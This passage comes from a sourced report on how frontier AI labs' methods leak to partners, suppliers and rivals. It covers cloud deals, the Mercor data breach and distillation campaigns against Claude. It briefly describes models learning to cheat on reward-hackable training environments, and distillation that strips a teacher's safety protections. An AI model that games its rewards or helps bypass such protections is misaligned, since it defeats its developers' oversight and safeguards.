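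The most senior researchers who leave often start their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to start a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google agreed to invest in the new company and supply its computing.

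## Chip makers, cloud providers and investors

Google's agreement to invest in Discovery Loop and supply it with computing power follows a common pattern. Frontier labs need more chips and money than they have, and get both from a few very large companies, several of which build their own models. A lab has to tell these companies something about its work to get useful help from them.

### What each partner needs to know

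Chip makers need the information earliest, because a new chip takes years to develop. Its designers must guess how large models will be by then, how precisely they will store numbers and how much data the chips will have to exchange. A lab already planning those models can tell the designers. Chip makers also write the software that connects a model to the hardware, and they can tune it better if they know which operations run slowly. Nvidia, the largest chip maker, sells to almost every lab, so each customer relies on confidentiality agreements and the discretion of Nvidia's engineers.

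Cloud providers rent out chips and keep them running. They bill for each training run, so they know how much compute it used, which frontier labs rarely publish. If a run crashes, the provider's engineers may see why. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent chips to labs that compete with their own model teams. They can set up an internal firewall, with rules and access controls that separate the staff who serve a customer from the staff who build a competing product.

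Investors mostly ask about plans, costs and results, and some back several labs. Fortune (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture firm Sequoia among Anthropic's investors, and Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI. An investor who hears that a lab will spend heavily on one type of training has the kind of hint that shortens a rival's search. Confidentiality terms don't always hold. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote to investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, and about a week later Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) mentioned the letter.

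The best evidence on what partners share comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) summarises the documents, though the companies' evidence stops in September 2024 and the staff concealed which company wrote what.

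At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. Collins's laser builders learned from one another in much the same way. Early in one partnership, a cloud provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Another provider expected to learn the "art" of refining models sooner through its partnership than by waiting for its own models to mature. At least one provider had its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which labs forbid ordinary customers to do.

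The documents also provide some evidence of how well firewalls work. One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but FTC staff found signs that several of the companies saw the two as linked. At least one provider tracked how often cloud customers chose its own models over other developers' models, and used the figures in business decisions. These practices suggest that commercial information moves fairly easily inside these companies, though neither practice gives away a training method.

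### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". At about the time the FTC began its inquiry, an unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights.

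OpenAI and Microsoft have since published the outline of their contract. The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 separate Microsoft's rights to models and products from its rights to research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Several of the dates depended on OpenAI declaring that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, and on an independent panel agreeing. Microsoft announced amended terms on 27 April 2026.

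| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032 | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Rights until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Allowed, with a limit on compute until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | API products only on Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Microsoft's first |
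| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October definition of research excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The definition presumably still covers knowledge such as pretraining methods and data recipes, which are harder to recover from a finished model.

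The research category includes models that OpenAI builds only for internal use, so under the October terms Microsoft would have rights to a model even if OpenAI refused to release it to the public. This matters for the argument that a cautious lab can keep dangerous capability to itself.

The terms also did not stop Microsoft from using what it learned to compete. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The compute limit applied if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI. But OpenAI described that limit as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

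The April announcement leaves unclear what happened to the research rights. Willison (2026) notes that the companies confirmed the AGI definition and process as recently as February. Willison reads the new wording, under which payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as the end of the AGI clause. If the clause has ended, the right to OpenAI's methods may now simply run to 2030, or the companies may have changed it without saying so. The amendment was at least their third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), so even a clear end date might change.

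Despite all this access, Microsoft has not become a frontier lab. It had no model ahead of Meta's in the April 2026 ranking. Because Microsoft also had the chips and the money, this is some evidence that a leader's methods are not enough by themselves. The evidence is limited because Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models without building its own, and its earlier terms may have restricted it. The October terms say it can "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies such a restriction, so its results over the next few years will be a better test.

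### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic shared less with its partners. Two people familiar with its agreements told The Information that neither Amazon nor Google gets access to its weights. Both companies sell Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds, so the weights are presumably stored on their machines in some form. If so, "no access" means in practice that contracts and technical controls keep the providers' staff from reading them.

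Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, states that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold a class of non-voting shares. Shareholders without a vote can still learn a good deal about the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and make some of Amazon's funding depend on computing capacity. Google therefore has to be shown the revenue before it pays. The published contracts black out the targets and the price of the chips.

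Anthropic depends heavily on both companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

Amazon probably has more to learn from working with Anthropic than Google does. Anthropic's engineers work closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future versions of its Trainium chips, so Amazon hears in detail what a frontier lab needs from its hardware. Amazon's own models are not among the leaders, so it may not have found a good method itself, but it has the chips and engineers to use one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this position the "Goldilocks zone". Google already trains frontier models on chips of its own design and would often have reached the same conclusions without Anthropic's help, but as a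 direct competitor it could use anything new immediately.

Their shareholdings, however, give them a reason to prevent leaks. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*). A leak that badly damaged Anthropic would cost Amazon a lot of money, probably more than a somewhat better Amazon model would earn. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, but it has a leading model of its own to protect.

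Amazon's interests are becoming more complicated, however, because it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which intends to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). If Anthropic's advice makes the next Trainium faster, OpenAI can benefit by renting the faster chip, even if Amazon never repeats what Anthropic told it.

### What Nvidia passes on

Nvidia does this on a larger scale. It sells chips rather than access to a leading model, so it gains when more customers learn to train large models well. Its CUDA software, which developers use to program its chips, had about four million users by May 2023. Meta, EleutherAI and others had already used Nvidia's Megatron code in building large language models. Nvidia now also releases its own Nemotron models and the recipes for training them.

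Suppose a leading lab complains that its chips spend too much time waiting for one another, and Nvidia fixes the problem in a software library that all its customers use. If training runs then use 42% of the chips' theoretical capacity instead of 35%, every customer gets a fifth more computing from the same hardware. If the lab had found the fix itself and kept it secret, it would have gained about two months on its rivals, assuming methods improve threefold a year. Instead, it gets the same gain as Nvidia's other customers, even though Nvidia has not told them how the lab trains its models.

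The most disputed case concerns DeepSeek. On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the US Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" on H800 chips, which US export rules had by then barred from China. He cited records that Nvidia had given the committee. The records covered 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

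The letter quotes only short phrases from the records, and the two most striking ones are weaker evidence than they seem. One attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other gives the number of chip-hours that DeepSeek-V3's training took. Both appear almost word for word in DeepSeek's report on V3, where they describe DeepSeek's work. Nvidia's staff may well have contributed to that work, but they may also have copied these phrases from the report, and the full records would settle the question.

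In its published reply, Nvidia responded to Moolenaar's concern that the Chinese army was using DeepSeek's models, but neither confirmed nor denied the technical help. A spokesperson said that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it made "no sense" for the Chinese military to depend on American technology (Channels TV, 2026).

Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time, and that Nvidia had treated it as one that deserved "standard technical support". Nothing quoted in the letter suggests that Nvidia gave DeepSeek another lab's methods. Nvidia's engineers could have helped a great deal just by drawing on their knowledge of the company's chips and their experience with many customers who had the same problems. Nvidia also gained some know-how from DeepSeek. According to the records, it used DeepSeek's R1 to write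 low-level code for its chips, and it said one purpose of the relationship was to improve its own products.

### Licence, experience and breach of confidence

OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its technology under a license, and both companies have confirmed this in writing. The FTC documents show that other AI developers also shared some core technology with their cloud partners, but do not make clear how much of it the partners used.

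Public evidence only partly shows what suppliers learn from one customer and use for all of them. One participant in the FTC's inquiry estimated that joint chip design had given cloud partners more performance for the money. But nobody has published a measurement of how much a rival lab gained from a supplier's experience with a leading lab. The Trainium example and most of the case for treating Nvidia as a channel are inferred from how the business works.

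Breach of confidence, where a supplier gives one lab's secret to another or uses it beyond what the contract allows, is so far only a suspicion. One company's internal document mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research, which shows only that someone feared it. The FTC staff said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, and Melissa Holyoak, one of the commissioners, dissented from the part of the staff report that discusses this risk. A breach could easily go unnoticed, since the provider's model team could claim to have had the idea itself.

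### What a lab can hold back

A lab can limit the number of companies that learn its plans by using a single supplier. OpenAI did this for years with Microsoft, but Microsoft got very broad rights in return. Relying on one supplier also becomes impractical when it cannot provide enough chips. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. OpenAI can now use any cloud, and Anthropic buys computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX as well as the three big cloud providers.

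Firewalls are cheaper, and they let a lab keep several suppliers. A lab can ask for a separate support team, refuse to host the provider's engineers, and forbid the provider to use its data for anything except the service, but it may then wait longer for help when a run fails. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five-level scale for protecting insights adds supply-chain checks at level three and compartmentalises the supply chain at levels four and five. A chip designer might then learn which calculations have to run fast, for example, but not what kind of training they are for. Labs talk to chip designers mainly to get hardware designed around a new method, and this restriction would make that harder.

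The most expensive option is for labs to do more of the work themselves. Anthropic plans its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Running them would hide failures and workloads from a cloud provider, but not from the company that sells the chips. A lab that also designs its own chips can keep more of its plans from Nvidia. Google comes closest to this, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models. But even the big chip designers seldom own factories. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, and a lab with its own chip would also have to show its design to a manufacturer.

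## Companies that sell training data and evaluations

A company that supplies training data can learn what a lab is teaching its models, because the lab has to describe what it needs, just as a chip manufacturer can learn what hardware a lab wants. The best-known suppliers, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write problems, grade models' answers and help build practice environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets feedback.

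Labs need experts because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is any good, so labs pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. Mercor says about 30,000 of them work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

One supplier often works for several rival labs. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's clients, along with newer labs such as Thinking Machines. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models.

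### How an order reveals a method

凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a rubric, a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Managers called the customer only "the client". Katya's next project involved grading real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Anyone on that project could guess that some chatbot company cared about language learners in Southeast Asia. The supplier's managers can infer much more because they know the client's name.

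| Part of the order | What the supplier can infer |
|---|---|
| Subject | The skill the lab wants to improve |
| Format | The type of training: ideal answers suit imitation, ranked pairs suit a reward model, and tasks with a checker suit reinforcement learning |
| Rubric | What the lab rewards and penalises |
| Required difficulty | What the lab's current model can and cannot do |
| Volume and repeat orders | How much data the lab thinks it needs, and whether the last batch helped |

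Suppose a lab orders 2,000 spreadsheet tasks, each with an automatic checker, and accepts only tasks that its unreleased model solves in one to three of ten attempts. The supplier now knows that the lab is using reinforcement learning on office work, and roughly how good the model is at it. If the lab then orders 20,000 more, the supplier can infer, without paying for a training run, that the first batch probably worked.

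Repeat orders are an imperfect clue to which ideas hold up in a large training run, since projects also stop for reasons nobody explains. Katya's first project ended within days. The supplier also doesn't see the training algorithm, the compute or how the lab mixes the new tasks with other data. But a supplier with several leading clients can still make a fair guess about what works, which is hard for follower labs to learn. According to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a piece of investor research, some clients also hand over outputs from unreleased models, safety data and product plans.

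### Meta buys half of Scale AI

Scale's customers could share all this information with it as long as none of their rivals owned it. In June 2025, Meta, a direct competitor of those customers, bought 49% of Scale, which knew what they had ordered, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang kept a seat on Scale's board and planned to take a few Scale employees to Meta.

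Google was Scale's largest customer. It accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Reuters figures cited by Verdict. Within days of the deal, Google was reportedly planning to cut ties and talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling back too.

OpenAI's departure is harder to interpret. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but a few days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was leaving (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment, and that it needed more specialised work than Scale could provide. If this is true, OpenAI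 would have left even without Meta's investment, and only Google's reported exit is good evidence that labs feared a leak.

Customers who left Scale could hide their new orders from Meta, but Scale's staff still remembered the old ones. That knowledge would have gone out of date quickly, especially about OpenAI, which had already moved much of its advanced work elsewhere. Nobody has publicly shown that Meta used it. Meta's models improved over the following year, but Meta was also hiring from every leading lab at the time, which could also explain the improvement.

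Mercor was one of the suppliers OpenAI turned to instead, and in September 2025 Scale sued it in a federal court in California. Scale alleged that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and business, and had pitched Mercor to one of Scale's largest clients before leaving. Mercor replied that the employee had old files in a personal online drive, but that the company had never opened them and had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The dispute was about winning customers rather than training models, but a supplier's notes on what a customer wants can describe the customer's training plans, so a lab's know-how could pass between two suppliers without the lab knowing.

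### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials. The malicious version was available for only hours, but developers download the library millions of times a day. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). On 30 March an extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed to hold about four terabytes of Mercor's data. It remains unclear how the gang got the data.

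The Next Web (2026) used court filings and the hackers' claims to list the data stolen from Mercor: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. By this account, more than 70% of the data concerned people Mercor had hired or interviewed. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of over 40,000 people.

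How much training data the hackers took is much less certain, and the size of the files is a poor guide. If a written task and its rubric take up ten kilobytes, one gigabyte holds 100,000 of them. Toner told the Senate that much of the stolen data could probably train advanced models. Toner's testimony cites Kannegieter's article *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* for this, but Kannegieter writes that it is unclear how much annotated data or information about the labs' processes got out.

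The hackers reportedly asked $1 million for a copy and reserved the right to sell more copies. Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so a buyer who got even one day's finished work would have paid less than Mercor paid for it. Rubrics from several clients would be worth more, since a trailing lab could use them to compare what different leading labs reward.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by July. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated its exposure, Benzinga reported. Anthropic declined to comment. Contractors filed at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to a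 Wall Street Journal excerpt published by BHRRC, a human rights organisation. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims and calls them speculative.

The breach did Mercor little commercial harm. Its half-year revenue was up 70% on the year before, and by July it was negotiating a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Most labs seem to have decided that getting the data was worth the risk of another leak.

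No buyer of the stolen files has come forward, and nobody has publicly linked the files to a particular model, though a buyer could have used them without anyone noticing. Kannegieter was sure that Chinese developers would try to get them, reasoning that several had already trained on American models' outputs. That suggests a motive but doesn't show that any of them obtained the files.

### Evaluators and FrontierMath

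Evaluators measure what a model can do, sometimes before its release. An evaluator with early access learns that a new capability is possible and sees how the model behaves, but seldom needs to know how the lab trained the model. Evaluators also hold test questions, which can make test results unreliable if they reach the lab.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, raised concern because OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding at around the same time. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had kept it from speaking earlier, and admitted that it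 should have pushed harder for permission. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

The public version of o3 scored around 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, Epoch's problem set had changed, and OpenAI may have let its model compute for longer.

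The arrangement was unfair to competitors because a lab that has the questions can tune its model to them, or use them to decide which version to release, while its rivals haven't seen them. But the problems didn't reveal any other lab's methods to OpenAI, or OpenAI's methods to Epoch. A few hundred problems would also make a small training set. There are similar doubts about other tests. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data business, relays claims that some companies in China buy questions to climb public rankings.

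### Shortcut or commodity

Labs trying to catch up can buy training data from American suppliers instead of stealing it. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That averages about $83 million per lab, less than half of what Google had planned to pay Scale in 2025. The estimate is thirdhand, since Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

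How much of Mercor's revenue comes from Chinese labs is in dispute. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, put it at about 2% in the second quarter. In December Mercor's chief executive said it was less than 1% and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He was answering critics from Micro1 and Scale, which compete with Mercor. The Chinese business may grow, because Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers, as Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

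Some evidence suggests that buying training data works as a shortcut. Mercor used 1,928 expert-written tasks to train an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29% (from about 77 tasks to 131). Mercor was advertising its own product, but the training set was strikingly small. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, though it presents this as an opinion rather than a measured result.

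Forbes also reported that suppliers offer standard datasets to several buyers, which may save Chinese labs time testing training approaches. Leading labs' know-how can spread legally through such sales. If a supplier has learned from those labs' orders which tasks are worth building, its later customers benefit from experiments they didn't run, even if the supplier never says whose experiments they were.

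Others see the data as a commodity that followers can get anywhere. 硅星人Pro describes many new Chinese suppliers, among them UniPat, which was less than a year old when it was reportedly negotiating to raise $300 million. The going rate is 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of office work. After touring several Chinese labs, Lambert (2026) found in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that they tended to build their reinforcement learning data themselves. Xiaomi has even given environments away.

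Ordinary training tasks do look like a commodity, but hard and reliable ones are still scarce, and those are what a follower would pay an American supplier for. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) notes that in two thirds of Xiaomi's released environments, the logs of past code changes leaked information, which gives a model a chance to find the answer instead of working it out. A model trained on such tasks learns to cheat. Chinese labs have started measuring what each purchase adds and blacklisting suppliers of messy data.

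Tencent asked for data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI as well as finance, according to Roko's Basilisk. This may be the most uncomfortable detail for a cautious lab, which can withhold a model that is too good at hacking but can't control who else buys training data on hacking. ChinaTalk's investigation did not establish that any reported sale covered cybersecurity or biology.

### Splitting orders, working in-house and auditing

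The cheapest precaution is to split orders among several suppliers. Ha (2025) reports in *Google reportedly plans to cut ties with Scale AI* that Friar described Scale as one of many vendors. Splitting orders by skill hides the overall plan better than splitting them by volume, because a supplier that gets a tenth of the tasks by volume still sees the whole rubric. But using more suppliers means more companies hold something worth stealing. If each has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach rises from 5% with one supplier to 23% with five. Separate teams of graders may also apply the same standard differently.

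A lab can pay for exclusive use of an environment, but resale keeps prices down. A supplier that sells an environment to five labs for $300,000 each earns $1.5 million, so a lab that wanted exclusive use would have to pay about five times as much.

A lab can keep the rubrics away from suppliers by moving the work in-house, and Mercor's investors worry that its customers will do this. The lab would save only a limited amount, because Mercor already passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. It would also have to find and manage thousands of specialists, often for projects that last days. Those specialists would still see the tasks and could later work for someone else.

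Audits can check who has access to a client's files and whether the supplier keeps clients' data separate. They are less likely to catch an attack like the one on Mercor, which began in a software library that thousands of companies trusted. Kannegieter wants the federal government to help by sharing threat intelligence, testing defences and responding to incidents, as it already does for some defence contractors. Dagher (2026) complains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington has so far given suppliers little attention compared with chip makers. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul told the New York Post that data companies should have to choose between US government contracts and customers linked to the Chinese military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

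Auditors can also carry know-how between labs. CMLKevin and Sun propose to place staff inside Chinese labs to find and fix broken environments, and to publish the kinds of failure they see. That could make the models safer, but the same staff would learn what several competing labs train on. Toner suggests that evaluators work on the lab's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. The lab then keeps control of its secrets, but it also controls much of what the evaluators see.

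## Training on another lab's model outputs

A follower that can't afford Mercor's experts can get a leading lab's model to write training examples instead. This is called distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Labs routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones, as Toner told the Senate. The dispute is over companies that train on the answers of a competitor's model after the competitor has forbidden it.

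### From question to training example

Distillation through an API takes four steps. The follower collects questions about whatever it wants its model to learn, such as fixing bugs in software. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Then it throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. It can check code by running it and mathematical results by comparing them with known solutions, but for most other work it needs a person or another model to judge. Finally, it trains the student to write the answers that remain.

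In that last step, the student predicts each answer one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. If *p* was 50%, the penalty is 0.69. Adjusting the student's weights until *p* reaches 80% cuts the penalty to 0.22. Over millions of tokens, the student learns patterns that it can also use on new questions.

A lab that distils its own model can use more than the text the model writes. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that authorised distillation can use the teacher's probabilities or its internal activations. Suppose the teacher gave one word a 70% chance and another 25%, then wrote the first. The lab can train its student to reproduce both probabilities, while an outside customer usually sees only the word.

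A follower can make up some of the difference by filtering the teacher's answers well. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of hard problems at the first attempt. If the follower asks for four answers to each problem and the attempts are independent, at least one answer is right for 97% of the problems (1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974). By keeping only the correct answers, the follower can train its student on solutions to nearly all the problems. In practice, the gain is smaller because a model that gets a problem wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

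Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can keep training on it.

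The university's researchers published what they had done, but warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for stronger rivals to make the next breakthrough.

### What the student learns

A student can learn from a good set of answers how to split a long job into steps, which software tool to use and when to check its work. It also picks up the teacher's tone and layout, along with complete solutions to the problems in the set. The follower decides what to ask for, so the student can learn things the teacher's developer never wanted to teach. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censors.

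The student doesn't get the teacher's weights. Toner told the Senate that nobody can steal a model wholesale by distillation, which is only one part of a longer training process and lets a developer speed up or skip some of the other parts. The student is also usually less capable than the teacher. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that foreign copies do not have the full capabilities of the American originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The phrase "minimal performance loss" in the Frontier Model Forum's brief refers to distillation in general, including by labs with access to the teacher's internals.

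Even very large collections of model answers are small compared with the text used to pretrain a model. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, about half of one percent of a three-trillion-token dataset. Post-training datasets are far smaller, as the 10,750 examples from Shanghai suggest, and the teacher's answers could make up most of the student's training data at that stage. A follower therefore still has to pretrain its own model, or start from one that somebody has released, before distillation is of much use.

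Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that distilling a frontier model can help a follower reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to better general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. The protections that stop Claude from helping an attacker do not pass to the distilled model. If Anthropic is right, a lab could refuse every question about pathogens and still make a follower's model more dangerous. Anthropic describes this capability gain as a finding of its own research but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

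### Product or know-how

A distiller mostly gets the product of the leading lab's methods, not the methods themselves. A stolen training method stays useful from one generation of models to the next, but answers collected from Claude become outdated when Anthropic releases a better version, and the distiller has to collect new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese lab, was collecting Claude's answers when a new Claude model came out, and moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

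A follower can train on a frontier model's answers to make up for know-how it lacks. The frontier lab puts a lot of money and judgement into working out which examples improve a model, and its model's answers give the follower some of the benefit of that work. Toner groups this practice, known as distillation, with threats to training data and says that recreating a competitor's data this way could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

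Using another lab's model as a grader may be an even better substitute. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, using it as the reward model for reinforcement learning. A follower that does this doesn't need to recruit human judges or know what instructions Anthropic gave its own judges.

The reasoning a model writes before answering reveals more than the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this text can contain information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Readers still couldn't learn from the reasoning which training algorithm OpenAI used or how it chose the training problems.

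Some of the alleged use was engineering work rather than distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and practice environments and to research model design, and that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Claude's knowledge of building models presumably comes mostly from public sources, so Alibaba would have gained skilled labour without necessarily learning Anthropic's secrets.

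Distillation spreads know-how, but it is a poor way to learn another lab's methods. A company that uses it can stay fairly close behind the leader without learning how to get ahead.

### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and intermediaries hid the labs' identities. The labs mostly wanted examples of coding, tool use and long tasks.

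In June it added Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September the figures were much higher. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
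| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but over its two weeks it was sending more than three times as many requests a day.

The exchange totals overstate how much new material each student learned from. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's replies, and that Moonshot saved at least some for training. Most of Z.ai's requests asked Claude to clean up text that the company had already collected. However, Anthropic found in its own experiments that far fewer exchanges can produce a large improvement.

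Passing on customers' requests also sent information the other way, to Anthropic, a competitor. One request, from an employee of a Chinese technology company who thought they were using DeepSeek, contained the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, calls them allegations by the provider and warns that they cover different periods for different companies. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular labs with high confidence, partly from request records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also competes with the companies it accuses and wants governments to act against them. But OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, and in papers that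 Reuters found, Chinese researchers, some of them at Alibaba, openly describe how they trained models on OpenAI's answers.

### The government's accusations and the replies

Kratsios sent his memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April 2026. It accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and promised to share intelligence about them with the labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* also quotes his prediction that detection would improve and his view that developers who built on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

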